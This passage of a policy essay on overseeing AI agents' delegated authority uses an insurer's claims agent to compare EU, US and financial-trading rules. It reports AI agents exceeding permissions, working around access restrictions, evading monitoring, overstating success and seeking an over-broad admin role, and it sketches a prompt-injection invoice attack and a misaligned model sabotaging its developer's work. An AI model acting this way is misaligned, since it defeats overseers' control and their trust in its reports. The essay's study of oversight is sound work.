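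Anthropic's own staff gave the agent more autonomy, much as a sensible manager might, without anyone needing to make a formal decision. From August to December 2025, the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The evidence is less clear for agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. People were involved in an estimated 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, and the study treats these estimates as upper bounds. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so the study offers little evidence about work like paying claims.

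### When approval becomes a habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless. The difference between the two rates suggests that users read plans more carefully than requests, or that plans leave more to disagree about.

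Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for Anthropic and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. They blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the general problem of people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

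The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better in their real jobs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with its own automatic checks, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers all worked in the same environment. If the agent made a wrong recommendation on 2% of the 2,500 claims between $500 and $2,000, there would be 50 mistakes. Claims handlers who behaved like the testers would catch 8 or 9 of them when fresh and 2 or 3 when tired.

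Users can also turn a habit of approving an agent's requests into a written permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because a program can do almost anything that a direct command can. Someone who creates such a rule to stop repeated questions about one harmless program may not realise how much else it permits.

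A supplier can also change the autonomy of many customers' agents at once. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Customers who had chosen a different setting kept it, and large businesses had more time to prepare. For other users, an agent that had asked permission before acting would now go ahead unless the checks blocked it.

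This change may well have made the agent safer. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Different people may have used the two modes for different work, so the comparison is not conclusive. But together with the controlled test, it suggests that regulators should not assume that removing human approval always adds risk.

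### What outsiders can find out

A new tool may extend an agent's authority further than a higher limit would, and outsiders have little chance of finding out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries about safety. Only four of the agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Nearly all 30 relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so products with different tools and permissions often share a model. A test of the model alone cannot distinguish between them.

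Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms where customers can set up their own agents. For these, Staufer and colleagues describe the most capable version a customer could readily configure, which may be quite different from what a particular customer permits. They also exclude agents that companies use only internally. The insurer's claims agent would therefore not appear in the index, and the public would learn its payment limit only if the insurer published it.

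Managers may not have a complete picture either. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One, who leads digital platforms at a national ministry, reported that 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the ministry was still writing its policies. Bosch and colleagues propose that an organisation takes on too much risk when it gives an agent more authority than its testing, oversight and governance can support, and creates needless friction when its controls are heavier than that authority requires. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and their sample is too small to show how common either problem is.

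### Actions beyond permission

Some agents take actions that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around access restrictions. Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Outside researchers have seen similar behaviour in ordinary programming work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 sessions, and severe cases of overstating success in a similar share. Some agents also merged code without authorisation.

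An unauthorised action is more serious if it changes what the agent can do later. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, but automatic checks stopped it. If they had not, the new role would have given technical permission for many later actions that nobody had meant to allow.

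The limits of an agent's permission are not always clear. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify whether the agent may use any website, whether it may pass work to other agents, or when it must ask for consent. Lawyers have long dealt with similar questions about people who act on someone else's behalf. A manager who tells the claims agent to clear the backlog by Friday leaves just as many questions open, including whether it may split a payment to avoid waiting for a reviewer.

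### The insurer under each kind of rule

Raising the insurer's limit from $500 to $10,000 would not trigger a capability-based rule, because the model stays the same. The model's developer may have continuing duties to assess its risks, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of tools, settings and surroundings. Developers may also be unable to observe those risks afterwards. Anthropic cannot reliably link a business customer's separate requests into one session, and it cannot see whether anyone there reviews the result. It might never learn that the insurer's handlers had stopped checking $5,000 payments.

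Whether a decision-based rule applies depends on the kind of decision, and the agent has been deciding claims since the first $250 payment. Paying ordinary insurance claims is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties would not apply at any limit. If legislators added claims to the list, the same duties would apply at $500 and at $10,000. If they instead wrote a rule that began at $1,000, it would cover the insurer after the first increase, but a regulator would find out only if the insurer had to report the change or reclassify its system, perhaps through a register of delegated decisions. A required report could still be wrong, because the insurer might sincerely say that people decided the larger claims even if handlers were signing them without reading them.

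The AI Act has one duty that could reveal growth in an agent's authority, but it covers few private companies. Before using a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, a company must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights. It must send the results to the authorities and update the assessment when circumstances change. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this assessment is done only once or periodically, whereas an agent's behaviour may change often enough to need continual monitoring. The company would also have to notice the change, which is unlikely if its reviewers have gradually stopped paying attention.

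An entity-based rule for AI developers would not apply to the insurer, which only uses a model. An insurance supervisor that oversees the whole company has a better chance of noticing that the agent's authority has grown, because its examiners can come back and ask about anything the company does. But they will not see the change in the accounts, because the insurer pays the same $9 million a month on these 9,500 claims whether people or software approve the payments. The clearest sign is that its handlers spend 50 hours a month on review instead of 400.

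Examiners would quickly discover a raised limit if they asked who could approve which payments. They could plant errors to detect lapsed approvals, and compare the agent's current access with its access a year earlier to find new connections. All of this depends on examiners thinking to check, and supervision of the whole group did not protect AIG.

Events outside the company matter too. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues that an agent's authority can stop being justified even though the agent has not changed. One example is a trading agent that was tested only in normal markets and keeps trading during a severe disruption. Similarly, a hailstorm might bring the insurer 3,000 extra claims averaging $5,000. The agent would pay out another $15 million without review, far more than its usual monthly total, even though every payment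 would be within the limit.

### A stronger model with the same permissions

Suppose instead that the insurer leaves the limit at $10,000 and replaces the model with a stronger one. This could trigger a capability-based rule, but the duties would fall mainly on the model's developer and would probably concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The insurer would learn little about water damage claims from the developer's tests. As with the hospital's discharge system, a decision-based rule might require nothing new. An insurance supervisor would learn of the replacement if it asked about important changes in the insurer's technology.

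The new model may be an improvement. If the share of money it paid wrongly fell from 2% to 1%, wrong payments would fall from $180,000 to $90,000 a month. But the managers chose the limit based on the old model's record, and the new one may make mistakes on different claims. A handler who had learned to double-check the old model's decisions on roof repairs might not know which of the new model's decisions to check.

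Shajari argues that after a relevant change to the system, an organisation should let an agent keep its authority only if current evidence about the changed system supports it. That evidence might justify more authority or less. Shajari built software that recalculates an agent's authority in this way and tested it in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the idea can work in one setting, but not that it prevents harm in others.

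A stronger model can also make an existing permission more powerful. Permission to pay up to $10,000 allows the same payments whichever model the insurer uses, but what an agent can do with permission to run Python programs depends on the model. A weak model might use that permission only to add up invoices, while a stronger one might be able to find a password in a shared folder and alter the payments database. If the weaker model's limitations helped keep the database safe, the insurer loses that protection when it upgrades, even though its list of permissions hasn't changed.

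### When European law treats a changed system as new

The AI Act has two main provisions for systems that change after they come into use. One covers changes of purpose. An employer that sets up an ordinary assistant to rank job applicants, for example, takes on the provider's duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under amendments adopted in June 2026, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. Providers of general-purpose assistants already have a reason to exclude such uses. A customer that ignores the exclusion may therefore take on a provider's duties without the information to carry them out.

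The other provision covers "substantial modification" of an already high-risk system. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment, and if a customer made the change, the customer becomes the provider.

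Neither provision would apply to the claims agent, which is not high-risk and has the same purpose after each increase in its limit. The provisions could matter to a life insurer, because assessing applicants and setting their premiums is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppose the insurer's agent does this alone for policies up to €100,000, and an underwriter checks its decisions on larger ones. Raising the limit to €1 million would not change the agent's purpose, but it might be a substantial modification if the agent's original assessment relied on the underwriter for human oversight.

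The answer would be different if the provider had said in the original assessment that customers could adjust the limit. The insurer could then argue that the provider had planned for the change and that no new assessment was necessary. That argument is reasonable if the provider tested the system on large policies as well as small ones. If it did not, the broad description has only reduced the number of later changes that require a new assessment.

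Replacing the model is more likely to be a substantial modification, because the accuracy and robustness results in the assessment came from the old model, although the provider may have planned for updates in advance. Overall, the Act still seems better suited to regulating a switch to a stronger model with the same permissions than an expansion of the existing model's permissions.

Gardhouse and colleagues find the same weakness for AI agents in general. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, so they can increase when the company using it grants it new tools or permissions, even ones that have little to do with the system's stated purpose. The legal duties do not increase to match. The company's only duties relevant to the agent's performance are to keep logs and monitor the system. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the problem to a law that treats models and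 systems as separate objects with fairly stable risks.

They note that California and New York avoid some of these difficulties by basing their heavier duties on features of the developer, but that this leaves out capable agents from smaller companies. Their conclusions about Europe come from reading the law. The high-risk rules are not yet in force, so no authority has had to decide whether a new permission is a substantial modification.

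### How banks' powers grew letter by letter

American banks gained much of their authority to deal in derivatives in small steps. The National Bank Act, which dates from the 1860s, allows national banks to carry on "the business of banking" and whatever is incidental to it. A bank could ask the OCC, its supervisor, whether that phrase covered a new activity, and the OCC would reply in an interpretive letter. *The Quiet Metamorphosis* (Omarova, 2009) traces how these letters widened banks' powers from the 1980s onwards.

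In 1987 the OCC allowed a bank to enter swaps linked to commodity prices if it matched each one with an opposite swap. For example, if the bank agreed to pay an airline when oil prices rose, another customer had to agree to pay the bank when they rose, so the bank took little price risk. In 1990 the OCC allowed unmatched swaps, as long as the bank hedged their combined remaining risk. By 1993 it was allowing banks to buy and sell physical commodities as a hedge. It also gradually loosened its rules on derivatives based on company shares, and in 2000 it allowed banks to hold shares to hedge them, although national banks generally could not buy shares for their own account.

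At each step the OCC could say that the new activity resembled something it had already approved. Omarova argues that the letters together turned large banks from cautious lenders into dealers in financial risk, through decisions that looked routine and attracted little public attention. The words "business of banking" never changed, just as "paying claims" would describe the insurer's agent whether it paid $1.5 million a month or $9 million.

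Individual steps often had good reasons. A bank that has promised payments linked to the price of oil is safer if it owns some oil to cover them. The insurer's managers could likewise defend each increase by pointing to the agent's record under the previous limit. But officials who compare each request only with the last one may never consider whether they would have approved the whole change at the start.

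The banks' powers grew more openly than an agent's authority might. A public agency approved the steps in writing, so Omarova could reconstruct the sequence years later. The insurer would have similar records of its raised limits, and probably of new connections to its systems, but no record of when its handlers stopped reading the claims they approved.

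## What would oversight of delegated decisions look like in practice?

To create a record like the OCC's letters for AI agents, a regulator could require firms to write down which decisions they delegate and to approve any increase in delegation before it takes effect. Securities regulators already require much of this for trading algorithms, which place orders too quickly for a person to check each one.

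### The rules for trading algorithms

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the main duties. A broker must have controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it looks like a mistake or would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), so a broker cannot just rely on its customers to check their own orders.

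The EU's equivalent is Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on investment firms. The article, in *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to tell regulators that it does so, set limits, and test and monitor its systems. Regulators can ask at any time for a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests, but they do not approve each algorithm.

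A second set of rules, *General Organisational Requirements*, gives the details. Before a firm starts using an algorithm, it must limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of exchanges it uses. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the algorithm and every substantial update. For each material change to the software, the firm must record what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. The limits matter more than this ability because cancelling orders cannot reverse trades that have already gone through.

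A firm cannot avoid these duties by having a person approve each order. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines the timing, price, quantity or any similar feature of an order, even if a trader must authorise the order before it goes out. Software that only points out an opportunity is not covered, provided the trader then carries out the trade without an algorithm.

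### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on the eight servers that divided large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function had originally stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and didn't test whether the function still worked.

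On 1 August, 212 small customer orders triggered the function, and it kept sending new orders for shares Knight had already traded. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these trades accumulated, but no software stopped the trading when the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop would have acted almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that showed the positions without the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

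Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the engineers had no instructions on when to disconnect the system. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old function too.

Knight's paperwork was also poor, which matters to anyone who hopes a register will control AI agents. When the rule took effect, the compliance department mainly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked. It did not ask what would happen if the order-sending system failed. The list left out an important trading desk until July 2012, nearly a year late. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied.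 The SEC fined the company $12 million.

Merrill Lynch's software enforced trading limits, but they were too high to be useful. In one case the limit was 5 million shares per order, equal to about 63 days of normal trading for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. The SEC blamed such limits for at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 (*Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes*, 2016). A regulator therefore has to compare limits with normal activity as well as check that they exist.

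A Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion by mistake. Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024) reports that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a long list of warnings without reading them all.

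ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue, from hard blocks, which traders cannot override or avoid by splitting an order. EU firms must have hard blocks, and they are also expected to check the running total when an algorithm divides a large order into small ones. The same check would catch a claims agent that split a bill to stay under its limit.

The European rules also deal with gradual change better than the AI Act does. ESMA warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they alter its decision rules or risk limits, use it in a new market, replace a supplier or retrain a model. This part of the guidance is not binding, however. When European regulators examined firms' controls in 2024, they found that most firms had controls in place, but that practice varied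 and was not always robust.

### Named people and planned changes

Records are more useful if someone has a personal reason to keep them accurate. Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms, regulators must approve a firm's most senior managers. Each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify every year that the people who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

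Under the regime, regulators can hold a manager responsible for how the firm supervises a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier properly. Regulators have brought few such cases, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of a penalty changes managers' behaviour. It also matters who is held responsible, because a claims handler who approves an agent's payments would be easy to blame, as Ben Green warned, but only someone more senior can turn the agent off or lower its limit.

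The rules for medical software show how companies could change a system without asking for permission each time. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explains how it will test each one and assesses the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans might allow the company to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a test set. The company would have to apply again if it wanted the software to look for tumours as well.

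An insurer could have a similar plan for raising its agent's limit, with the test written down before anyone knows the result. The plan would have to be specific, because one that allowed "adjustments to the payment limit" would permit the same gradual growth as having no plan.

American bank regulators have long required something close to a register. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate each one, and have it challenged by people with enough independence, knowledge and influence to get it changed. The guidance covered quantitative models such as credit scores. In April 2026 regulators replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these are new and changing quickly. Banks still have a general duty to manage the risks of AI agents, but the most detailed American precedent for an inventory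 now excludes the systems most likely to gain authority.

### Proposals for AI agents

Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for an agent and limit its tools and access before using it. It also advises them to decide which actions need a person's approval, especially those that are hard to reverse, and to check whether that approval remains effective, since people may come to trust an agent too much. It recommends testing agents before release, introducing them gradually and continuing to monitor them. The framework is a good list of what to record, but because it is voluntary, it provides no way to find out who has ignored it.

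Feng and colleagues would have an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level, and the body would run its own tests. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and working environment, so a developer that gave the agent a tool for changing a database, for example, would have to renew it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for themselves, has adopted their five levels.

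The paper's proposed test starts by letting the agent work alone. If it succeeds often enough, it gets the highest autonomy rating. If it fails, a user gives approvals, then advice, and then more active help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the rating. The test therefore partly measures ability, though it is meant to keep ability and autonomy separate. An agent that never asks for help but does poor work would fail the first round and might get a low rating despite running unsupervised.

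The levels also leave out how much is at stake. Feng and colleagues call a user an "approver" if the agent consults them only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important action. The insurer's staff would be approvers whether the agent asked them about claims above $500 or only above $10,000. A certificate could help a regulator see how an agent works with people, but the regulator would also need limits on money and volume.

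Other proposals describe the delegated authority itself. Arora and colleagues would first make an organisation justify using an agent instead of simpler software, and say in advance what result would prove the choice right. In their hypothetical hospital example, discharge delays and medication errors must fall by at least 20% over 90 patients. An agent proposed for reviewing computer code would not be justified, because the work is predictable enough for a simpler system. If an agent is justified, a policy sets out what it may and may not do, what information it may keep, and when it must stop or call a person. Two experienced practitioners advised on the scheme, but no organisation has yet tested it on a working system.

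Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, focus on making such permissions enforceable. In their design, each delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time, and an agent that passes work to another agent can pass on only part of its authority. They prove that their rules can be added to a company's existing access controls, and they use large artificial examples to measure how much the added rules slow access checks.

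Shajari deals with permission that becomes outdated between a decision and its effect. Suppose an agent gets permission for a trade and queues the trade, but the firm then lowers the agent's limit because of new evidence. A system that checked only at the start would still carry out the trade. Shajari's software numbers each version of the agent's authority and checks the number again just before the trade. If the version has changed, the agent has to ask for permission again.

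### A specimen register entry

The invented entry below combines parts of all these schemes. It is for the insurer's claims agent, with a payment limit of $2,000. At that limit, the agent would normally pay about 280 claims a day, worth roughly $133,000.

| Item | Entry | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Pay valid household claims. The agent may not refuse a claim or change a customer's bank details. | Software blocks the forbidden actions |
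| **Money limit** | $2,000 per claim, counting all payments on that claim together | Software |
| **Volume limit** | 400 claims and $200,000 a day, after which the agent stops until a manager restarts it | Software |
| **Reversibility** | Payments wait until 5 p.m., and staff can cancel them until then. Afterwards the insurer has to ask for its money back. | Software, until 5 p.m. |
| **Tools** | Read policies and claims; send payment requests. No running of programs and no creation of accounts or passwords. | Software |
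| **Human review** | Claims handlers decide every claim above $2,000 | Software sends them the claims; only inspection shows whether they read them |
| **Responsible person** | The head of claims, by name, and a deputy who can also stop the agent | The insurer's statement |
| **Evidence** | Experts decided 300 past claims of $500 to $2,000 again, and agreed with the agent on all of them. The test used the current model. | Honest reporting and spot checks |
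| **Expiry** | 30 June 2027, when the limit falls to zero unless the insurer renews it | Software |
| **Fresh approval** | Needed for a higher limit, a new type of claim, a new tool or data source, a different model, or a fall of more than a quarter in the hours staff spend on review | Software for the limit and tools; reporting for the rest |

The daily limit is about one and a half times normal activity, so it allows for a busy day but not for a runaway error. If the agent began paying every claim twice, the insurer could lose at most $200,000 before the agent stopped, and nothing if staff noticed before 5 p.m. The agent might also reach the limit after a hailstorm, and managers would then want to raise it quickly. The European trading rules address the same problem by letting a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances,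 after the risk department has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

If experts examine 300 randomly chosen claims from the range the agent is allowed to pay and find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% of claims in that range wrong. To raise the limit to $10,000, the insurer would need a new sample of claims between $2,000 and $10,000.

The last item is there because a fall in review hours may be the first sign that handlers have stopped reading the claims they approve. The cause may also be innocent, such as better software for displaying the files, so a fall should lead to a check rather than an automatic penalty.

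### What software can enforce

Software can enforce a limit if every action passes through a point that the agent does not control. This works well for payments. The insurer's payment system can add up the amounts and refuse any request that would take the total over the limit, whatever the agent's reasons. The system should check again at 5 p.m., for the reason Shajari gives. If managers reduced the limit to $500 at 2 p.m., the system should hold back a $1,500 payment that the agent requested at noon.

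This protection fails if the agent can change the settings or use another route, such as an employee's account. Ibrahim and Li argue that an agent should always have its own identity instead of impersonating a user. This would help the regulator as well as the insurer, because comparing the payments approved under agents' identities with the register would reveal any unregistered agents. If agents borrow employees' accounts, their decisions will be recorded as the employees' own.

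Other items depend on someone telling the truth. Software can confirm that a test report exists, but not that the experts chose the 300 claims fairly or read them. It can record that a handler pressed "approve", but planted errors are a better test of whether the handler was paying attention. It cannot check whether the head of claims understands the agent well enough to be responsible for it. Shajari says that in his own system, too, writing a requirement into the software guarantees nothing if the software cannot detect whether anyone has met it.

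False or missing entries are therefore the register's main weakness, and Knight's incomplete list shows that they can be accidental. Regulators can reduce the problem by choosing their own samples and by comparing the register with records the firm keeps for other reasons, such as bank statements and staff timesheets. A penalty for the named manager gives that person a reason to make the same comparison before the regulator does.

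### What it would cost

The amount of work needed to gather evidence depends more on how certain the regulator wants to be than on the size of the firm. Suppose an expert needs half an hour to decide a claim again, so that a sample of 300 takes 150 hours. For the large insurer, raising the limit from $2,000 to $10,000 saves 100 hours of review a month, which makes up for the time spent on the test in six weeks. An insurer one-twentieth the size would save only five hours a month and need two and a half years to make up the same time. It would also need six months to receive 300 claims in the new range.

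A regulator could accept weaker evidence from the small insurer because its agent handles less money. A sample of 100 claims without an error would show, with the same confidence, that the error rate was below about 3%. The agent's supplier could also test it on pooled claims from many small insurers, although each insurer would still have to show that its own claims and settings were similar. Below some amount of money, a short entry with a hard limit and no formal test would be enough.

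Regulators have limited time too. If 1,000 insurers each registered 20 decisions and renewed them twice a year, a regulator that spent one hour on each renewal would need 40,000 hours a year, or more than 20 full-time staff, for that industry alone. An hour would also be too short to find a badly chosen sample. The approach in MiFID II takes less of the regulator's time, because firms approve their own changes and keep the records, and the regulator asks for the ones it wants to see. This works only if the regulator does ask for records and firms expect it to.

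Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, doubts that governments can acquire enough technical knowledge by themselves. She proposes that they set the required outcomes and license private companies to work out the technical requirements and check that firms meet them. The firms would choose and pay their own private regulator, much as the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the companies it supervised. Hadfield answers that the government would oversee the private regulators and could withdraw their licences. It would still need enough expertise to recognise a lenient one. Boddy and Joseph suggest leaving some of the oversight to insurers, who could charge more for riskier agents, but that would depend on Boddy and Joseph's unproven way of measuring agents.

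Hadfield also proposes a public register of the agents themselves, which would link each one to a person or company that others could sue. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid, so a government could stop most of its business by cancelling the registration. This register would be simpler to run than a register of decisions, because each agent would need only an identity and an owner. But it would not record the limits on an agent's decisions, such as whether the claims agent's limit was $500 or $10,000.

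The hardest burden to reduce is describing open-ended work. Paying claims is one decision repeated thousands of times, with an amount attached to each. The task in Kolt's example, where an agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million through online sales, is much harder to describe. Hadfield points out that such an agent could commission market research, sign contracts with suppliers, arrange warehouses and insurance, hire people and set prices. Nobody could list all these decisions beforehand, and any attempt at a list would be out of date within days. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform, and would instead restrict the resources it can use.

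For the online shop, the owner could give the agent its own bank account with $100,000, forbid borrowing, and require approval for any contract that lasts more than three months or costs more than $5,000. These limits would apply whatever the agent decided to sell. They would control how much the owner could lose, but they would not stop the agent from selling unsafe toys or misleading customers, because it could do either without spending much.

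Firms could also choose, to some extent, how broadly to describe a decision. ESMA has found this problem in trading, where some firms treat many different activities as a single strategy and others claim to have thousands. An insurer could register "handling claims" as one decision, so that almost nothing counted as a change, or register every type of broken window separately, making the list too long for an inspector to read. ESMA's solution is to define a strategy by its objective and by behaviour that a supervisor can observe and test. This works for paying household claims up to $2,000, because an expert can decide the same cases again and compare the results. It is much less useful for a general assistant that drafts a contract and reorganises the customer database on the same day.

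## Which harms does each approach miss, and can they be combined?

A register of delegated decisions can limit an insurer's payments, but it would not have protected Hugging Face from the attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, because no business had delegated it. Borio and colleagues choose between banking rules by asking whether an activity can break down while the firms that perform it survive. For AI, a similar question is whether the failure starts in how an organisation delegates a decision, in the model, or in how a developer runs its business. Whoever controls the place where it starts usually has the first chance to prevent the harm.

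### Six harms

In the table below, "before" means that, before the harm happened, the rule would already apply and could make someone look for the fault. The last column assumes a rule triggered by the developer's size. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

| Harm | Where it starts | Capability rule | Decision rule | Entity rule for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
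| A lender's system wrongly refuses a loan | The lender's data and its reliance on the score | **Not at all.** A simple formula can make this mistake. | **Before**, through testing, and **after**, through explanation and appeal | **Not at all.** The lender doesn't build advanced models. |
| A claims agent pays every claim twice | The insurer's limits and software | **Not at all.** The developer's tests don't cover the insurer's payment system. | **Before**, if the law lists claims and requires hard limits | **Not at all**, usually. The developer can't see what the insurer permits. |
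| Hundreds of insurers make the same mistake because they use the same model | The model, or an update to it | **Before**, if the model is above the threshold and the tests cover this kind of work | **After**, usually. Each insurer sees only its own errors. | **Before**, if the developer must check updates and watch for faults |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's network | The model's abilities and the developer's safeguards | **Before**, through testing and safeguards | **Not at all.** No organisation delegated the attack. | **Before**, but only if a large developer built the model |
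| A thief copies a model's weights | The developer's security | **Before**, if the duties include security | **Not at all.** The theft involves no delegated decision. | **Before.** The duties can also cover secret algorithms and staff vetting. |
| A misaligned model sabotages work inside its developer | Training, and the authority the developer gives the model | **Before**, if the duties start before release | **Not at all**, unless the law lists AI research | **Before.** The rule applies to the company before training starts. |

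Some of these answers would change if the deployer had its own supervisor. A bank supervisor can ask about loan refusals, and an insurance supervisor can ask who approves payments. This supervision is also entity-based, but it applies to the business that uses the model, and many businesses have no such supervisor.

A failure can also depend on both the model and the authority delegated to it. In a prompt injection attack, a fraudster might send the insurer an invoice with hidden instructions to pay the maximum. The attack works only if the model follows the instructions and the insurer has let the claims agent make the payment. Suppose the fraudster tries 1,000 times, the model follows the instructions once in 100 attempts, and the payment limit is $10,000. The insurer would lose $100,000. If the insurer lowered the limit to $500, it would lose $5,000. If the developer instead improved the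 model so that it followed the instructions once in 1,000 attempts, the loss would be $10,000. With both changes, it would be $500.

### Starting with the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules for the most advanced AI to start with the company that develops it. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Only spending towards training models on large and varied data to do a wide range of intellectual tasks would count. Because planned spending counts, the law could apply to a new company before it had finished its first large model. Legislators could choose a different amount, count only spending on computing, or add a test based on the model.

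Their argument relies partly on a comparison between medicines and banks. American law regulates medicines one product at a time, which suits an industry where development is slow and manufacturers seldom do anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight if its internal processes fail. AI developers are more like banks, because they keep changing systems that customers already use. The comparison with banks is weaker for downloadable models, because the developer has no more control over them after release than a manufacturer has over a pill it has sold.

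Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a failure in one part of a developer can spread to the rest. A developer might use a misaligned model to build the next model or to monitor its own computer security. An employee working for an outside party might secretly corrupt the process that checks models for dangerous behaviour. A regulator who then examined each model separately would rely on results the failure had already made worthless.

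Company-wide duties also avoid the need to define a "new" model. A law that requires a report with each new model has to specify how much a developer can change an existing one before it counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities or behaviour in anything they are training, storing or running. A developer might also have to report between regular reports if it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

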